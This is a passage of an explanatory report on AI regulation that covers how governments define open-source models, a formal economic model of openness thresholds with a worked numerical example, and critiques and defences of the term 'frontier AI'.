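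What counts as open-washing depends on how "open source" is defined, and governments have defined it differently. A 2024 Singaporean framework expected an open-source model to include all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain it. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023 mentioned a possible exemption for open-source models without defining them. The EU's exemption requires public weights, information about the architecture and use, and a free licence, but not the training data. inno3 thinks Europe's drafters designed this exemption hastily, borrowing ideas from software licences, and that it allows open-washing. The Commission's 2025 guidelines have since partly addressed this by excluding restrictive licences. inno3 advises on open-source licensing and proposes its own licence note, so it also has a stake in how Europe defines the term.

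The EU Act also excludes open-source AI systems, as distinct from models, unless they fall into a regulated category such as high-risk systems. Since the Act imposes no duties on systems outside those categories anyway, inno3 concludes that the exclusion relieves no one of any duty and is better read as a political statement.

Closed developers have the opposite interest. If a government restricted the release of weights, customers who now run free models would have to pay for access, and new companies would find it harder to build on other people's work. The experiments on removing safeguards suggest that a closed company's warnings about open weights may be correct, but the warnings are weaker evidence than the experiments. OpenAI's position is mixed because it sells closed models and has also released the open-weight gpt-oss.

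Governments have their own commercial and strategic reasons to support open-weight models. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them partly because American ones could become global standards. China's developers have published many of the strongest open models, which lets foreign companies use Chinese technology without sending data to China. In Europe, open models can help reduce dependence on American services. Each of these governments would lose something by restricting open weights, which may help explain why none of the main AI laws does so.

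### An economic model of openness rules

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers might respond to different definitions of "open source". In its model, a generalist company builds a base model with performance α₀ and chooses how open to make it, from ω = 0 (closed) to ω = 1 (everything public, with no restrictions on use). A specialist company then fine-tunes it to performance α₁, and the two share the revenue, which equals α₁. The regulator sets an openness threshold, θ. If ω is below θ, the generalist must pay p, the cost of the duties that open models are exempt from.

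The generalist's profit is:

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

with the last term dropping out if ω is at least θ. Here δ is the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε is the value of the reputation it gains from openness, and c is the cost of running the model. The term α₀ω is the cost of documenting and releasing it. Opening the model therefore saves running costs and avoids the penalty, but sacrifices revenue.

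A simplified example uses α₀ = 1, δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.01, and leaves out the specialist's improvements and any renegotiation of the revenue shares. A closed model earns the generalist 0.49 before the penalty. If the regulator sets the threshold at 0.3, a model that just meets it earns 0.073, so the generalist will open the model only if the penalty exceeds about 0.42. At a threshold of 0.6, the generalist would lose 0.34 by opening the model. It would then keep the model closed and pay the penalty, or withhold the model if the penalty exceeded 0.49. If the base model were five times as good, the penalty needed at a threshold of 0.3 would be five times as large.

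Qiu and colleagues find three kinds of outcome in the full model. When the base model is weak, a well-chosen rule can benefit both companies, because the specialist improves the model enough to make up for what the generalist gives away. When the base model is strong, a rule can still make it more open, but mainly by moving profit from the generalist to the specialist. If the threshold is too demanding relative to the penalty, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays the penalty.

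In the model, many generalists that comply open their AI models exactly as far as the threshold requires. Much of what critics call open-washing may therefore be an ordinary response to a lenient definition. A stricter definition would lead some companies to open their models further and others not to open them at all, depending on what the exemption is worth.

The European exemption for open models excludes those classed as posing systemic risk, so it gives developers of the strongest models no benefit. Below that level, it saves some documentation work, which probably costs little compared with the revenue from a successful closed model. By the logic of Qiu and colleagues' model, the exemption mostly rewards developers who would have published their weights anyway.

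The model reduces openness to a single number, although a company might publish its weights and hide its data. It also has only one generalist, so it can't represent a company that gives a model away to take customers from a rival. That may be why it fits Moonshot badly, which published the weights of models close to the frontier. Qiu and colleagues assume that more openness and better performance are generally good, and say that a regulator would have to consider safety risks separately. Their results are therefore about who gains from a definition of open source and don't show which definition is safest.

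### The argument over the word "frontier"

Some critics object to the name of the regulated class, as Gina Helfrich does in *The harms of terminology: Why we should reject so-called "frontier AI"*, an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*. The word "frontier" is flattering because it makes companies sound like explorers, and four of the largest developers adopted it in 2023 when they founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Keller (2024) complains more broadly in *Beyond the Buzz* that commercial institutions define most of the vocabulary of AI. His main example is "artificial general intelligence", which companies have turned into a business milestone although nobody agrees on how to recognise it.

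Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, attacked the policies that came with the word in AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He argued that concern about future catastrophes distracts from harms already documented, and that billionaires had paid for policy fellows who promoted this agenda to the British and American governments. AlgoSoc is a research programme that receives Dutch government funding.

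Dobbe's technical argument is stronger than his argument about funders. Engineers have long known that software becomes unsafe when it is too complex for anyone to understand and approve. A general-purpose model is that kind of software, and its harms mostly emerge when people use it in a particular setting. He concludes that a "safe frontier model" is a contradiction in terms and that licensing such models would only help their developers keep them secret. His points about complexity and setting support rules for particular uses, such as the EU's rules for high-risk systems. But they also apply to complex models behind the frontier, and they aren't a reason for regulators to ignore a model that can take over a simulated company network without human help. Whether licensing protects secrecy depends on what the licence requires developers to disclose.

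Defenders of the term reply that a narrow class lets lawmakers impose heavy duties on a few companies and spare everyone else. Ball argues that frontier developers are so few that a government can oversee them without hiring many new staff. Maldonado calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and wants a capability-based definition that regulators update regularly. She wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that receives money from large technology companies. Those companies would benefit from a narrow class, but so would many small developers. Her claim that fixed thresholds will catch hundreds of models matches independent forecasts.

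This reply works only if "frontier" covers the right companies or models. Defining it by company would keep scrutiny on everything the largest developers make, while defining it by model frees them from scrutiny of any product less capable than their best one, as OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4.1 shows. New York's original spending test and its later revenue test were both meant to identify large frontier developers, yet they classify a company like Safe Superintelligence differently. Because "frontier" can take any of these definitions, a company can support regulation of "frontier AI" and still lobby for a definition that leaves it out.

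Other writers keep the term but try to limit what it implies. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends "frontier AI" for the most advanced models at a given time but warns against governing only those models. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that their proposals depended on frontier models being too expensive for most people to build. If millions of people could build them, regulators might need to focus on how people use the models and on defences against dangerous uses.

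*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) goes further and defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed compute threshold. Its definition includes agents and robots built on the most capable models, and the boundary moves with technical progress and with the tools and permissions a model has. A company would find it hard to escape this definition by training more efficiently. The definition would also give a lot of power to whoever decides which models meet it, which under most current company frameworks is the developer.
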